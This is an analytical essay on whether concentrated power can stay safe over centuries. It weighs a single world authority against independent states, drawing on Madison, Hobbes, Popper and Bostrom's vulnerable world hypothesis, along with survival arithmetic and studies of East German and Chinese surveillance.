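# Whether power can be kept safe over the long term, and the case for and against a single world authority under wise rulers

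## What would it mean for power to be safe, and what is a singleton?

Political philosophers have long asked whether any form of government, or any quality of character in rulers, can keep great power from being abused over centuries. Plato put his hopes in rulers trained as philosophers. The framers of the United States Constitution relied more on elections and on officials who could block one another. Now that nuclear weapons exist and small groups might build something as destructive, the question has widened to whether a single world authority, run by wise and benevolent people and able to watch everyone, would be safer than the present collection of independent states.

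Both divided power and a single supreme authority carry dangers. Independent powers can destroy one another in a war, and if even one of them shelters or overlooks a small group with a weapon that could end civilization, the care taken by all the others may not prevent disaster. A supreme authority could deal with such threats by command, but if it went bad, there would be no independent powers outside it. A badly run state today has neighbours that may invade it, overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its people a model for reform. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) lists these protections and notes that none of them would operate in a bad world order with a single power at the top.

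In *Federalist No. 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison wrote that the difficulty in designing any government is that it must first be able to control the governed and then control itself. Both would be harder for a world authority, because it would have to control every laboratory that might make a catastrophic weapon and restrain itself without any pressure from abroad.

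### Four tests

Here, power is safe if its holders do not seriously abuse it and other people can correct them or take the power away if they do. A kind despot whom nobody can remove meets only the first condition, and only while he stays kind.

To keep power safe in this sense, a political structure must choose good rulers, keep them good while they hold office, replace them well when they die or leave, and remove them if they turn bad.

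Madison wrote in *Federalist, no. 57* that every constitution should aim first to find the rulers with the most wisdom and virtue, and then to take precautions to keep them virtuous. He thought representatives would feel some gratitude to the people who had elected them, that their pride would tie them to a system that honoured them, and that they would hesitate to pass harsh laws that also bound their own friends. But he thought exercising power would wear those feelings away unless elections were frequent, so representatives had to expect, early on, a day when their power would end and voters would judge how they had used it.

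A good ruler may also be replaced by a bad one, a separate problem that the ruler's own virtue does little to solve. The online essay *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* contains a parable about a wise king whose realm prospers so visibly that people in nearby kingdoms revolt and join it. Each new province strengthens the realm against foreign enemies but not against enemies at court. A rival noble poisons the king, beheads his own opponents in the dead king's name, and takes over the whole realm. Although the king was well chosen and stayed good, his realm's growth led to a larger tyranny than any of the old kingdoms could have produced.

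According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher rejected "Who should rule?" as the basic question of politics and asked instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He valued democracy mainly because it gives people a regular way to remove such rulers without bloodshed. This defence of democracy holds even if voters are not wise, as long as they can dismiss a government and it leaves when they do.

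The four tasks are separate, but they are easy to treat as one in a working democracy because elections contribute to all of them. A hereditary monarchy, by contrast, has a clear rule for replacing a ruler but almost no way to choose or remove one.

A structure can also survive without doing its job. In the parable, the wise king's flag still flies over the tyrant's cities. North Korea's constitution promises free speech, assembly and association, as ConstitutionNet's *Constitutions…in Dictatorships?* (2014) points out. In the University of Virginia's *Do Constitutional Rights Matter?*, the law professor Mila Versteeg reports that only 12.3% of the countries whose constitutions prohibit torture fully uphold the ban. A safeguard stops keeping power safe when it no longer restrains anybody, which may happen long before anyone repeals it. Figures on how long regimes or constitutions lasted will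 therefore tend to overstate how long they worked.

### What a singleton is

Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. He uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy. It would also have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

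This leaves the agency's form almost entirely open. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (an AI that far exceeds people in ability) that nothing else was strong enough to thwart. Bostrom even allows for an agency with no headquarters. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to favor one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can tell who is complying, everyone else has a selfish reason to adopt it too, and it may become universal. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does, the code and its followers together make up a singleton.

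A singleton could contain an enormous variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does now, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and prone to micromanagement just because large human bureaucracies often are.

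World government in the ordinary sense, a political authority over all states or people, is one of many types of singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach, and the United Nations is far from qualifying because it cannot overrule its most powerful members. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that every side would prefer to stop but no side will stop alone. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, and says it could be good, bad or neutral.

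Part of the definition seems to conflict with the removal test, because an agency that can prevent any threat to its supremacy can also prevent anyone from removing it. A world republic could offer a narrow way around this. Voters could replace one government after another, while nobody could overthrow the constitutional system itself. But all correction would have to come from inside that system, and officials who captured it would gain the power it uses to defend itself.

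### Why "reliably" and "long term" ask for so much

Suppose a safeguard, such as a court that strikes down illegal orders, has a 1% chance each year of breaking down for good. To last *n* years, the court has to survive every one of them, and the chance of that is 0.99ⁿ. Over a century this comes to 37%. Over a thousand years it is about 0.004%, or one chance in 23,000.

| Failure rate per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
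|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A 90% chance of lasting a thousand years requires a failure rate of about one in 10,000 (0.01%) a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used the same figure as a goal for reactors, aiming for no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. But nobody can test a world constitution many times before relying on it, as engineers can with pumps and valves.

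Each succession is a chance for things to go wrong, and these chances add up quickly. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, half of them within 10 years. At that rate, the average reign lasts about 14 years, and a thousand years would include roughly 70 successions. If each succession carried a one-in-twenty risk of a disastrous ruler, the chance of avoiding one for the whole thousand years would be about 3%. To raise that chance to 90%, the risk at each succession would have to be about one in 665.

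Real failure rates need not be constant. Machines often fail early from defects or late from wear, and the evidence on states is mixed. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) examined 168 empires with an average life of 298 years and found their lifetimes compatible with a constant risk, under which an old empire is as likely to end in a given year as a young one. At that rate (about a third of a percent a year), about six of the 168 would be expected to last more than a thousand years, and a handful did, including Elam in Iran and the Republic of Venice. By contrast, Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes an analysis of 324 pre-modern states in which the risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off.

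The studies may disagree partly because they count states differently. Ciliberti's data treat Rome and Byzantium as one state but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. He also notes that his statistical test can at most fail to find evidence against a constant risk, which is weaker than proving that the risk is constant. Neither curve looks firm enough to forecast how long a world authority would last. A more basic reason for caution is that all these states had neighbours. Ciliberti suggests that age made empires no safer because they were always competing with others for the same resources, and a singleton would have no such competitors.

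Circumstances could also push the rates far outside the historical range. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether human-level AI could make institutions last for millions of years, discusses what destabilised governments in the past: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellion. It argues that each might matter much less in future. If so, both good governments and tyrannies could last far longer than any have so far.

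The arithmetic above treats every breakdown as final, but the result changes if people can recover from one. Suppose that good government turns bad with a yearly chance *f*, and that people replace bad government with good at a yearly chance *r*. Over a long enough period, the share of time spent under bad government settles at *f* / (*f* + *r*). If *f* is 1% and *r* is 10%, so that a bad spell lasts ten years on average, the share is about 9%. If *r* drops to 1%, the share is half. If *r* is zero, it climbs towards 100% however small *f* is. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a similar argument about stable states in general, that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering one should eventually end up there. Over very long periods, then, a system that can dismiss bad rulers will do better than one that can't, even if it picks bad rulers more often.

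Repair also makes a big difference to overlapping safeguards. Suppose two safeguards each have an independent 1% chance of failing each year, and someone always restores a broken one before the next year begins. Both will fail in the same year only about once in 10,000 years, which is the rate needed for a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. Without repair, both will almost certainly have failed before the thousand years are up. However, independence is hard to achieve when the same ruler has reasons to attack the court and the press together.

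### How good is good enough?

These calculations need a line between success and failure. In *Singleton*, Stuart Armstrong proposes a deliberately modest one, defining a singleton as acceptable if it is "at least as good as any developed democratic government of ...". He asks whether people worried about human extinction should favour more global coordination, given that it would reduce several large risks but might end in a lasting tyranny.

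Armstrong seems to intend a lower bar than the best democracy on Earth, although "any", read strictly, could mean that one. He responds to people who would oppose every singleton that lacked some favourite feature, such as American-style freedom of speech. He says that some democracies probably lack it now, and asks whether life in them is so intolerable that extinction would be better.

Armstrong expects some readers to find the standard cowardly, since it gives up on anything better than present governments. He defends it mainly because people disagree about the ideal society, while the vast majority would prefer a democratic singleton to a despotic one. Anyone aiming at a particular paradise must also estimate how likely they are to reach it and how likely it is to turn out to be a paradise, and the people keenest on it are the least reliable judges of the second question. He adds that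 a democratic singleton would probably be a transitional state before AI or other radical technologies arrived, so its inefficiencies need not be permanent.

A commenter on the post doubted that a yes-or-no line was useful, because features such as government transparency could make one acceptable singleton much better than another, especially if early choices persisted. Armstrong holds that transparency matters to the decision only if an open singleton would be worth its risk of tyranny and a secretive one would not. That may be rare over a few decades, but it seems much less so over a thousand years, since a design feature that cut the yearly failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise the chance of lasting the whole period from 37% to 90%.

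Another weakness of the comparison with today's democracies is that they developed among rivals, a point Armstrong partly raises himself. He wonders whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without the example of revolutionary France, and concedes that the change might have happened faster or not at all. A world authority could copy the institutions of a well-run democracy exactly and still lack whatever part of that democracy's good behaviour came from the influence of other countries.

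## Which dangers would a single world authority remove?

The case for a single world authority builds on Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century argument that people who fear one another should accept a common ruler. Hobbes applied this argument to individuals but declined to extend it to states.

### Hobbes and the common power

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagined people living without government. He argues that they would be roughly equal, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with allies. Two people who want the same thing therefore become enemies, and each has a real chance of winning. Since everyone knows this, the safest course is to strike first and master as many others as possible. Even someone who would be happy to live within modest bounds has to do this, because neighbours who keep expanding will eventually overrun anyone who only defends.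 Hobbes adds that people also fight over reputation, but the argument works without that, and it doesn't require anybody to be wicked. His remedy is "a common power to keep them all in awe", strong enough that nobody has to attack out of fear.

Hobbes saw that kings stand towards each other much as individuals without a government do, "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies in neighbouring countries. Yet he proposed no ruler over the kings. He thought that kings keep their subjects at work even while threatening one another, so hostility between states does not bring the misery that those individuals suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) adds that he considered leagues between states lawful, and profitable while they last.

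Hobbes's reason for not extending his argument to a world government is thus a factual claim about how much ordinary people suffer from rivalry between states, and better weapons could make it false. Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, points out that Hobbes valued states only for what they do for individuals. If the system of states no longer keeps individuals safe, Hobbes's reasoning favours replacing it. Sætra gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine and climate change as examples, and he calls the conclusion Hobbesian but no longer Hobbes's own. In 1651, when Hobbes was writing, a small country could not have quickly destroyed a large one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Daniel Deudney has argued that destructive technology makes states as vulnerable as individuals in Hobbes's story.

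### World government after Hiroshima

Albert Einstein favoured a world government before nuclear weapons existed, but the bomb gave his campaign momentum. In 1946 he called for a world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons, under a constitution approved by governments and nations. The United World Federalists, founded the next year, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation with power over armaments. The cause had mainstream attention. Campbell Craig's essay *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) notes that as late as 1950 *Reader's Digest* was serialising a book by a world-government advocate and a US Senate subcommittee was considering motions in favour of world federalism.

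The main official attempt was the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. It failed late that year, which left the United States and the Soviet Union free to keep developing their own bombs. Craig believes its drafters quietly intended this. Soviet leaders rejected Western schemes for world federation as attempts to impose American capitalism on everyone. Goodwill alone might not have solved another problem. No state wanted to entrust its safety to a new authority while another state had atomic bombs or might soon have them, yet those bombs were the reason for wanting the authority.

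Around 1960 the American realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but neither could explain how to create one when Washington and Moscow would never agree to it. By Craig's account, the philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued that total disarmament was not going to happen, that world government was therefore necessary immediately, and that the only way to achieve it was a war against the Soviet Union. Even if world government was worth having, such a war could have caused much of the destruction it was supposed to prevent. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had raised the same worry in 1756 about a federation of Europe. He thought that only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent for ages.

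### Four coordination problems

According to Bostrom, the nuclear arms race is one of four problems that a singleton could solve but a world of independent powers may not be able to. Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to build a new weapon. Each would like an advantage over the other and dreads being at a disadvantage. Each would also rather neither built the weapon than both did, because that would save money. The table gives made-up scores for each outcome, with A's score first and higher numbers better.

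| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A scores 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both build and score 2 each, when they could have scored 3 each by both holding back. A promise to hold back changes nothing, because either side gains a point by breaking it.

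An authority above both states could change the scores. Suppose it has a probability *q* of catching a state that builds, and it imposes a penalty of *P* points on any state it catches. A state that builds then gains 1 point and loses *qP* points on average, so both states hold back if *qP* is greater than 1. The penalty must be more than 2 points if inspectors catch half of the states that build, and more than 10 if they catch a tenth. The authority must also be able to impose that penalty on the strongest state in the world.

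States can sometimes escape the trap without a ruler. If they face the same choice every year, the fear that the other side will stop holding back can deter each of them as a penalty would. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt successfully with a global problem. Nuclear weapons have been harder to deal with. He puts the cost of the arms race at well over ten trillion dollars, and decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, although every side accepted that the danger was real.

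Bostrom's second problem is a race to colonise space. He cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson which predicts that, without a singleton, competing colonists would burn up resources that everyone might have shared, because any colonist who conserved them would leave them to a faster rival.

The third danger is that one state, group or person might gain a decisive technological lead, for instance through superintelligence, and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the wealth. A singleton is an odd remedy for this, since Bostrom accepts that the winner might well become one. He hopes that people could form a singleton in advance and share the benefits more equally, though power would still end up in one place.

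Finally, evolutionary competition favours whatever spreads, and Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect that to be good. Suppose communities that give up art, rest and care for the old grow slightly faster than others. After enough generations, most people would live in such communities, although nobody had chosen this. A singleton could change which ways of life spread, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as the competitive pressure lasted. It would also be alarming for anybody to hold the power to decide which kinds of people flourish.

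### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019) adds dangers that could come from almost anyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and in Bostrom's view humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

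His main illustration begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Researchers later learned that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that it had taken only some glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. If the US government had closed every physics department, the expelled students would have wondered what the danger was. Some would have worked it out and told their friends, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method anyway.

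Governments might then have tried to confiscate the materials. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities, and the survivors live without glass or electricity under a regime of police raids, informers and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, order collapses, and the fighting may end only when nobody can build a bomb any more. In 1933, nobody knew whether physics would make such bombs easy to build.

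The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
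- The world has limited capacity for global governance, so it has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states see their vital security at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), a fall of more than half in global economic output for over a decade, or something equally bad. Bostrom deliberately sets this threshold below existential catastrophe, but 15% is still more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

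He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. In the first, "easy nukes" (Type-1), mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. The more damage a single attack can do, the less easy it has to be. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

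In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), the danger comes from a few powerful actors with strong reasons to attack. Many strategists think the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had forces, especially submarines, that could survive an attack and retaliate. In a hypothetical case where submarines are easy to track, a state loses nothing if there is peace, 10 if it strikes first, 100 if it is struck while it waits, and 60 if both sides strike at once. If it believes the other side will strike with probability *p*, its expected loss is 100*p* from waiting and 10 + 50*p* from striking. Striking has the lower expected loss once *p* exceeds 0.2, so a suspicion of just over one in five is enough to start a war even though both states prefer peace to every other outcome. If each state can retaliate after any attack, the one that strikes first also loses 100, so neither can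 gain by striking.

In "Worse global warming" (Type-2b), a great many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions would have warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C. He guesses that half the world's population might take a collectively ruinous action to save less than 1% of their individual incomes.

The last kind, "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), is an accident that nobody foresees, such as a physics experiment that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists regard that outcome as extremely unlikely, but their calculations can be wrong. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope.

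### Four responses, and what Bostrom endorses

There are four possible ways to make such a world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. Bostrom thinks stopping technology is unrealistic and would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, for instance by discouraging research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium with lasers. This could give humanity more time, but it would not fix a weakness that has no good protection.

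Changing motives could help a great deal if only two or three governments had to become more peaceful. It helps much less against easy nukes, where Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people a disaster would require. If the number required could lie anywhere across three powers of ten, with each power equally likely, then halving the number of would-be destroyers covers only 0.3 of one power and lowers the chance of disaster by about ten percentage points. If the range is six powers of ten, the chance falls by about five percentage points.

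That leaves policing and governance, and they help with different dangers.

| Danger | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | The main remedy | Needed if any state refuses to police its own people |
| Safe first strike | Little help, and might make war likelier | The main remedy |
| Worse global warming | Mostly unnecessary, since officials can punish polluters afterwards | Needed to make every state do its share |
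| Surprising strangelets | Little help | Helps only if it brings more caution |

The strangelet case is the clearest gap in the argument for a world authority. Bostrom defines it as one in which the people in charge would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they misjudge the risk. An authority could remove the pressure to hurry that comes from rivalry. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had known of a 1% chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, they might have tested it anyway for fear of Hitler. But ending the rivalry would not remove a danger that nobody suspects.

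Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it is true, he argues, only greatly strengthened policing and global governance would give civilisation a general ability to survive black balls. He calls this a *pro tanto* reason to favour these measures, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, and considers its strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He doesn't say whether the measures would be good overall, although readers often take the paper as a call for a global surveillance state, partly because it describes a scheme in which everyone wears cameras and microphones. He says almost nothing about the measures' downsides, on the grounds that they are already well known.

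The powers he has in mind are also narrow. Police would need to suppress acts that nearly everybody strongly opposes, and global institutions would need to settle only those disputes where failure means devastation. These institutions need not be a world government in the ordinary sense. Strong multilateral bodies would be enough for his argument, and so would one superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency, though the second option may not reassure people in other countries.

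### Is the world actually vulnerable?

Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making small groups more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his review of Bostrom's paper on Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend, though many people claim there is one for germs, bombs and hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who in 2018 plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed big support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

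These observations are several years old, and a flat trend is weak evidence against the hypothesis, which requires only one discovery. In the easy-nukes story, a chart of the damage done by small groups would have stayed flat until the recipe got out. But the weakness of this evidence is hardly a reason to believe the hypothesis. Hanson's point works best against the claim that the danger is already growing and that governments therefore need emergency powers now.

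Hanson also objects that the paper is one-sided. He argues that if Bostrom looks for new and extreme reasons to want more governance, somebody should look equally hard for such reasons to want less, and that policymakers handle extreme scenarios badly. Bostrom's best answer is that a reliable system of policing would take years to build, while the warning might be as short as hours or days, so a society that waits for ordinary evidence could act too late. That is a good reason to think about the problem early, but it does not show which extreme risk is larger. People would also have little chance to react once a tyranny that nobody can remove was in place.

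Faster progress will sometimes supply protections, such as vaccines against engineered viruses, as other critics expect. But a destructive technology may need to be used only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach almost everyone, so discovering both on the same day would not make people safe. There may be no good defence against some weapons.

It is also doubtful that many people want mass destruction. Most terrorists have political aims, so governments can sometimes bargain with them. Groups that want to end the world for its own sake are rare and may be incompetent, and some people who could already do terrible things have not done them. This is more reassuring about nuclear bombs than about pathogens. Suppose one person in 100 million would release a pathogen that could devastate civilisation, which makes about 80 people worldwide, and each has an independent 5% chance of succeeding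 in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. With one person in a billion, it is still 34%. But even if nuclear weapons were easy to make, bringing down civilisation would require destroying hundreds of cities, which 80 people with one bomb each could not do.

### Would the authority act, and would war end?

Bostrom writes that with effective global governance, the solution to the problem of a safe first strike "becomes trivial: simply prohibit" destructive use of the technology. Critics reply that an authority with the power to solve a problem may not use it. Many governments subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming within their own borders, where no foreign rival stops them from doing better, because a small group gains a lot while everyone else loses a little and hardly notices. A world authority could spread the cost of such favours over billions of people, who would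 notice even less.

This is a serious objection for dangers like worse global warming, where powerful industries profit from the damage. It is weaker for nuclear war or a deadly pandemic, because almost no one would profit and the officials themselves could die. The narrow powers Bostrom describes would mostly concern this second kind of disaster. He concedes, though, that rulers with automated police and workers might still be willing to sacrifice much of their own population.

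A world authority might also turn wars between states into civil wars. The American philosopher John Rawls, adapting a warning from Immanuel Kant, said that a world government would be either a global despotism or "a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife" (quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*). The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz likewise feared that resistance to such a government could lead to endless civil wars. A common government does not guarantee peace, since the American Civil War broke out inside a federal republic with an elected government and a supreme court.

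The most promising reply is Einstein's condition that only the authority should have offensive weapons. Rebels with rifles could start a terrible war, but not a nuclear one. Bostrom suggests either dismantling all nuclear weapons under strict inspection or letting the global institution keep some in case a state tries to build its own. The second option depends on the loyalty of whoever controls the arsenal. Bostrom notes that during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases", the devices for authorising a launch. If a world authority's commanders split in the same way, a civil war could become nuclear. Full disarmament would lower that risk, at least until one side built new bombs.

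## Could mass surveillance prevent misuse without being misused itself?

To stop an attack before it happens, a government has to know what people are doing in their kitchens and garages as well as in the street. Bostrom describes what this might involve in a thought experiment called "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century plan for a prison in which one guard could see every cell. He says the details are only for illustration. He deliberately gave the central device, the "freedom tag", an Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of ways a government could use it.

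### How the panopticon would work

In one hypothetical surveillance system, everybody wears a tag around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing, which objects are nearby and other clues. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer to ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Police may arrest the few who carry on after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only in spaces covered by other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

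The scheme has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors also monitor the officers. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised clip, and the authorities get the original only if at least ten of them vote to investigate. But encryption would no longer hide anything from the police, because the tag could capture the wearer's keyboard and screen.

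Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system would plausibly save money even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and cut spending on police, courts and prisons. People might also trust one another more. But these benefits depend on the system working as promised.

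### Rare plotters and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if its targets are rare enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million would be 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose that in a year the detector flags 99% of them, or 7,920, and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. That makes eight million false alarms, so a flagged person has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of being a plotter.

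| Innocent people wrongly flagged per year | Number worldwide | Innocent people flagged per plotter flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | about 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | about 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | about 1 |

Bostrom guesses that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Software alone would need the error rate in the table's second row to do even that well. The rates in the table are yearly, but the tag checks people all day. To flag only one innocent person in 1,000 over a year, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 365,000 on any given day.

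Human review would help. Suppose the officers clear 99% of the innocent people in the first row and mistakenly clear 1% of the plotters. About 80,000 innocent people and 7,841 plotters would remain under suspicion, a ratio of roughly ten to one. But the software or the officers would have missed 159 plotters. That is far too many if any of them could release a deadly pathogen, and the officers would come under pressure to flag people on weaker evidence. Engineers would also struggle to confirm that the software catches 99% of plotters, since they would have very few known plotters to test it on.

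The officers would have a great deal of power because they would decide whom to question, search or arrest. About 750 of them, working full time, could review all eight million alarms in a year at ten minutes each. Almost everyone they investigated would be innocent, so a target's innocence would not show outsiders that an investigation was abusive. If a ruler secretly added 10,000 political opponents to the list of alarms, the list would grow by about 0.1%, and each case would look like another false alarm.

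### A system waiting for a tyrant

Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because there might be no time to build it once a new weapon appeared. He accepts that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a system of total control already exists and a ruler need only switch it on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there, and hard to dismantle, when someone came to power who wanted to use them out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgment. Like the wise king in the parable, the well-meaning people who built such a system would increase the power a bad successor could seize.

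Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely by preventing a more reckless project in a crisis. This is possible, but the early system would have to be very safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance this century that a disaster will lead governments to build a surveillance system in a hurry, and half of such systems end in tyranny. The risk from waiting is then 10%, so building early lowers the risk only if the early system has less than a 10% chance of ending in tyranny over the century, or roughly 0.1% a year. Its safeguards would also have to last through the crisis that would have prompted the hasty version, when a frightened government would have the strongest reasons to suspend them.

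He also argues that protection against mass destruction might be worth some extra risk of totalitarianism. That depends on how likely each disaster is, which he doesn't try to estimate. He concedes that even a system that stayed uncorrupted might inspire other governments to build their own without the same democratic safeguards.

### What surveillance has done in practice

East Germany came unusually close to watching its whole population, though no government has put a tag on everyone. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, relied on unofficial informers, who made up around 1% of the population in the 1980s. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The ministry's official mission was a defensive one, to fight "agents, saboteurs, and diversionists" and protect the constitution.

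Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) dealt with this by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of East Germany's district borders. The central government made nearly all policy, but each district's Stasi office chose its own surveillance strategy, so these neighbours could have very different numbers of informers. The economists also predicted the number of informers in each county from the average elsewhere in its district, to isolate differences that came from the district office's strategy rather than local conditions.

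The effects were still visible after German reunification in 1990. A one-standard-deviation increase in the density of spies, more than a third of the average density, reduced trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations and a measure of cooperative behaviour by 0.18. It lowered individual income by €84 a month and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People in more heavily watched counties were also less interested in politics and less likely to be self-employed. These figures are from a working paper, and the 2021 journal version by Lichter and colleagues also reports persistently lower trust.

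This is good evidence that surveillance can do damage that outlasts the regime behind it, and it counts against Bostrom's hope that watching everyone would make people more trusting. It may not fully apply to cameras, though, because East Germans had reason to suspect that their friends were informers, whereas someone wearing a tag would mainly have reason to suspect the state. But everyone would also know that their friends' tags were recording them.

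Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. After unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly in the following quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras. In one 2018 contract, a municipal police department ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

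Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble. The economists used the weather, which affects whether people gather to protest but doesn't depend on police budgets. Weather that usually led to unrest led to less of it where police had already acquired more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which makes it less likely that unrest was lower simply because places with more police AI were richer or more modern. News reports are an imperfect record of protest in a country with censorship, but Beraja and colleagues found similar numbers in other sources, including Radio Free Asia. They don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

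Two of their other findings are relevant to turnkey totalitarianism. Police forces that bought more AI later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, so a ruler would depend on the cooperation of fewer officers. Companies that won contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting, which could make similar tools available to other governments.

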